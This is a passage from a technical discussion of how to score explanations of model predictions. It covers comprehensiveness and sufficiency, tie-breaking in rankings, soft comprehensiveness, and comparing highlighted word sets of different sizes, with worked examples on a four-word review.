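Here t is the number of results in the groups entirely above the cut-off, and R is how many of those are relevant. The group that the cut-off divides has n results, of which r are relevant. Only this group needs averaging, because reordering any other group doesn't change which results are in the top k. On 28,043 queries, the extra computing time was negligible for most of the six adapted measures.

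The formula doesn't work for removal tests. A relevant result adds the same amount to precision whatever else is on the list, but the effect of removing a word depends on which other words are missing. For the set {A, B, C] with a cut-off of two words, the formula gives two thirds of the whole set's score, or .30. The three possible pairs score .35, .15 and .10, which average .20. The formula overstates the score because "superb" and "moving" overlap, and most of the effect appears only when both are gone. An evaluator therefore has to score the possible sets directly. A 20-word set with a cut-off of ten has 184,756 of them, so in practice this means scoring a random sample.

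Ignoring how ties are broken can ruin a comparison. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol*, examined tests of product recommenders in which each row of data listed one product the customer had reviewed, followed by 30 random ones. Common sorting software leaves tied items in their original order, so the reviewed product ranked above every product it tied with. On 30,000 rows from Amazon's beauty section, a recommender based on three product attributes scored .85 out of 1 this way. When Guo and colleagues ordered tied products by an arbitrary code instead, the score fell to .17. This recommender produced ties in every row. The score of a different recommender, which produced ties in only 0.39% of rows, changed by .0004.

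The same mistake is easy to make with a selected set. If an evaluator gives the selected words a score of 1 and the others 0, this kind of software leaves each group in reading order. The review reads "superb moving drama today", so the ranking is A, B, C, D, and the set scores .303 instead of .28. If the same words were in reverse order, the set would score .257. The difference comes entirely from how the reviewer arranged the words, so neither figure measures the quality of the explanation.

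*Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) uses the expected score and the range of scores that different tie orders could produce. For {A, B}, the expected score is .28 and the range is .257 to .303. The ranking A, B, C, D is the best of the four orders consistent with the set, while B, A, D, C, which reverses both pairs, would do worse than the unranked set.

### Whether a set should lose marks for having no order

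*The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024), a paper on measuring the similarity of two rankings, describes two ways to understand a tie. The tied items may really share a rank, or their order may be unknown, in which case it makes sense to average over the possible orders. An unranked explanation needn't mean either. Someone who highlights "superb" and "moving" hasn't claimed that the words matter equally, and hasn't tried and failed to order them.

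Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a form of accuracy, so an evaluator can assess it only against a definite claim. They say a set of scores can be a claim about how much the output will change, the order of the features, or which features belong at the top. A selected set of features is one of the two claims that comprehensiveness and sufficiency test, and neither is about the features' order.

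The set should therefore score .35 for faithfulness on this test, without a penalty. The gap of .023 instead measures how much correct information the ranking adds. It is worth reporting separately because it matters to anyone who wants to shorten the explanation. Cutting the ranking to its top word gives .11, while picking one of the set's words at random gives .09 on average.

Information retrieval already has a way of handling ties that gives this result. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (2026) lists four standard remedies: reporting scores only at the boundaries between tied groups, using an arbitrary secondary order, simulating random tie-breaks, and calculating the expected score. The paper uses the last, but points out that a cut-off at a boundary needs no averaging. Apart from the start and end of the text, an unranked set has one boundary,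 at its own size, so scoring it only there applies the first remedy and gives sets no special treatment.

The values .28 and .35 are exact measurements of different quantities, so more computation wouldn't bring them together, and the evaluator has to choose which quantity to measure. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish procedures that estimate the same quantity from procedures that define different ones. Random tie-breaking and the exact average estimate the same quantity, and they give nearly identical results in Guo and colleagues' data, .1694 over 100 random orders and .1693 by formula.

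### Soft comprehensiveness

Zhao and Aletras reward correct scores without using cut-offs, by blanking out part of each word's vector, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. For a word with vector xᵢ and an importance score aᵢ between 0 and 1:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ

soft comprehensiveness = max(0, f(x) − f(x′)) / N

Here ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Each entry of eᵢ is 0 with probability aᵢ and 1 otherwise, and N is the null difference. Soft sufficiency instead keeps each entry with probability aᵢ. In Zhao and Aletras's comparison with random scores, each soft measure did better than its ordinary counterpart on three of the four datasets. Ordinary comprehensiveness was slightly better on the reading-comprehension passages, and ordinary sufficiency was better on the news items.

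This test can be applied to an unranked set only if all its words have the same weight, because unequal weights would rank the words in an order that the evaluator made up. A weight of 1 gives ordinary removal. The evaluator can choose a lower weight, but the choice affects the result.

A simplified version of the test, which deletes whole words at random instead of parts of their vectors, shows how. Suppose the ranking comes with scores of 1 for "superb", .5 for "moving" and 0 for the other two words. "Superb" always disappears and "moving" disappears half the time, so the average fall is (.11 + .35)/2 = .23. The set {A, B} with weights of 1 now scores higher than the ranking, at .35, even though the ranking has the same top two words and correctly puts "superb" first.

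The reason is that the set's weights add up to 2 and the ranking's scores add up to 1.5, so the set removes more of the text. Giving each of the set's words a weight of .75 makes the totals equal. Both words then disappear 56.25% of the time, and each disappears alone 18.75% of the time:

.5625 × .35 + .1875 × .11 + .1875 × .07 = .23

The set and the ranking now tie. Soft comprehensiveness avoids choosing how many words to remove, but a larger total of scores gives an explanation the same advantage as selecting more words.

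In one of Zhao and Aletras's examples, a news item about the American softball team, integrated gradients gave the words nearly equal importance. Its ordinary comprehensiveness was .186, about the same as the .194 for random scores. Its soft comprehensiveness was .997, against .003 for random scores. Zhao and Aletras attribute the difference to the soft measure's use of every word's score. But a result of .997 means the model's confidence in its prediction fell almost as far as it would with an empty input, and .003 means it barely fell. One set of scores may simply have blanked out much more of the text than the other. Comparing the total blanked out under each set would settle this.

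### Sets of different sizes

The sets {A, B} and {A, B, C} are unranked and differ only in length. The table also includes {A, B, D}, which adds the irrelevant word "today" to {A, B}.

| Method | {A, B} | {A, B, C} | {A, B, D} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | .35 | .45 | .35 |
| Minus the average set of the same size | .35 − .135 = .215 | .45 − .2625 = .1875 | .35 − .2625 = .0875 |
| Rescaled between the worst and best sets of the same size | (.35 − .03)/(.35 − .03) = 1 | (.45 − .10)/(.45 − .10) = 1 | (.35 − .10)/(.45 − .10) = .71 |

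{A, B, C} has the better raw score, {A, B} is better after subtracting the random baseline, and the two tie after rescaling. The same is true for sufficiency, where lower scores are better. {A, B} has a raw score of .03 and {A, B, C} has 0. Random sets of the same sizes average .135 and .0525, so {A, B} improves on chance by .105 and {A, B, C} by only .0525. Each set has the best sufficiency possible for its size, so they tie again after rescaling.

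The raw score is the right one for measuring how much of the model's confidence depends on the named words. Removing all the words lowers the probability by .45. Removing only {A, B, C} lowers it by the same amount, while removing only {A, B} lowers it by .35. A reader who wants everything that mattered is therefore better off with {A, B, C}.

Subtracting the random baseline shows how much better a selection is than a random choice of the same number of words. {A, B} has the larger margin because random pairs do little damage, whereas any three of the four words are likely to include "superb" or "moving". The averages include the set under test, which makes a noticeable difference only in very small examples. Leaving it out raises the margins to .258 and .25, so {A, B} still has the larger margin, but barely.

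Rescaling shows whether a different set with the same number of words would have been better. No such set would have been better than {A, B} or {A, B, C}, but {A, B, D} would have been better with "drama" in place of "today".

Rescaling is the best of the three for judging how well explanations of different lengths were selected, because the largest possible margin over random sets depends on the size of the set. It is .0575 for one word, .215 for two, .1875 for three and 0 for all four. On that margin, "superb" alone therefore scores below the padded set {A, B, D}, although no other single word would do better. Rescaling gives "superb" a score of 1 and the padded set a lower score.

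But rescaling can't determine how many words an explanation should name, because the best set of every size gets a 1. The rescaled score is also undefined when the explanation is the whole review, because the best and worst sets are then the same. The greatest practical obstacle is that finding the best and worst sets in a long text takes a search. A random baseline needs only a few dozen random sets, and the margin and the rescaled score always rank two explanations of equal length in the same order.

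Rescaling also helps when the models differ. Edin and colleagues describe two toy models with four features. One outputs .7 if feature 1 or feature 2 is present, plus .3 if feature 3 or feature 4 is present. The other adds the same amounts but requires both features in each pair. Removing features 1 and 2 lowers the output by .7 in either model. In the "or" model, this is the best possible pair, and removing the worst pair has no effect, so the rescaled score is 1. In the "and" model, removing features 1 and 3 lowers the output by 1.0, and removing the worst pair lowers it by .3, so the rescaled score for features 1 and 2 is (.7 − .3)/(1.0 − .3) = .57. The raw scores are equal even though only the "and" model has a better pair to remove. In the "or" model, removing any single feature changes nothing, so sets of one feature have no rescaled score.

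### Penalties for size

Another approach is to build a penalty for length into the score itself. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, did this for explanations that select part of a photograph. They distinguish the smallest region that is enough for a confident classification from the smallest region whose removal prevents one, which is much the same as the distinction between sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Their score applies only to the region that is kept. They crop the photograph to the tightest rectangle around the selected region, show the classifier the crop, and calculate:

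score = log(max(a, .05)) − log(p)

Here a is the crop's share of the image area, p is the probability of the class in question, and lower scores are better. The minimum of .05 keeps the score stable for very small crops. Selecting everything no longer gives the best score. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, the whole image scored 1.366 and a central box covering half of it scored .645. Dabkowski and Gal's own method scored .318, close to the .284 for boxes drawn around the objects.

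With this formula, halving the area improves the score as much as doubling the probability. That suits ImageNet, where a crop without evidence usually gets a probability near zero because there are 1,000 classes, but it doesn't suit a choice between two classes. In the four-word review, where a is the share of words kept and nothing is cropped, "superb" scores −1.22, {A, B} scores −.61 and {A, B, C} scores −.24. But "today" alone scores −.69, which is better than {A, B}, even though "today" has no effect on the model. It gets this score because it is short and the model's probability is .50 without any evidence. Using the rise above .50 in place of p would put "today" last.

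*GStarX* (2022), which explains classifications of graphs (networks of connected points, such as molecules), also applies a penalty to the comprehensiveness score, multiplying it by the share of the input outside the set. This gives {A, B} .35 × .50 = .175, {A, B, C} .45 × .25 = .1125, and the whole review 0. The random baseline puts the first two in the same order, but it corrects for the effect that extra words have on this particular model, whereas the penalty depends only on their number. For sufficiency, *GStarX* multiplies the loss of confidence by the share selected. The whole review still gets a perfect 0, so this penalty doesn't discourage selecting everything.

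Every such penalty requires someone to choose how much weight to give length relative to confidence. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) avoids that choice by fixing the area in advance and searching for the best region of that size. This isn't possible with a finished highlight or a chatbot's list, because its size is already set.

Research on graphs has run into this limit. *FlowX* (2022) observes that larger explanations tend to do better on both removal tests, so it compares methods only at similar sizes. This is easy when a ranking determines the selection. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) included two rival methods that don't rank the connections in a graph, so it couldn't fully control the size of their explanations. It compared the methods on samples where the sizes happened to be similar.

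Restricting the comparison to short explanations leaves each explanation unchanged but changes which inputs are included. If a method gives short explanations mainly when the classification is easy, the comparison will mostly cover easy cases for that method. The evaluator can instead draw random feature sets of the same size as each explanation, which keeps all the inputs, including those where the methods selected very different amounts.
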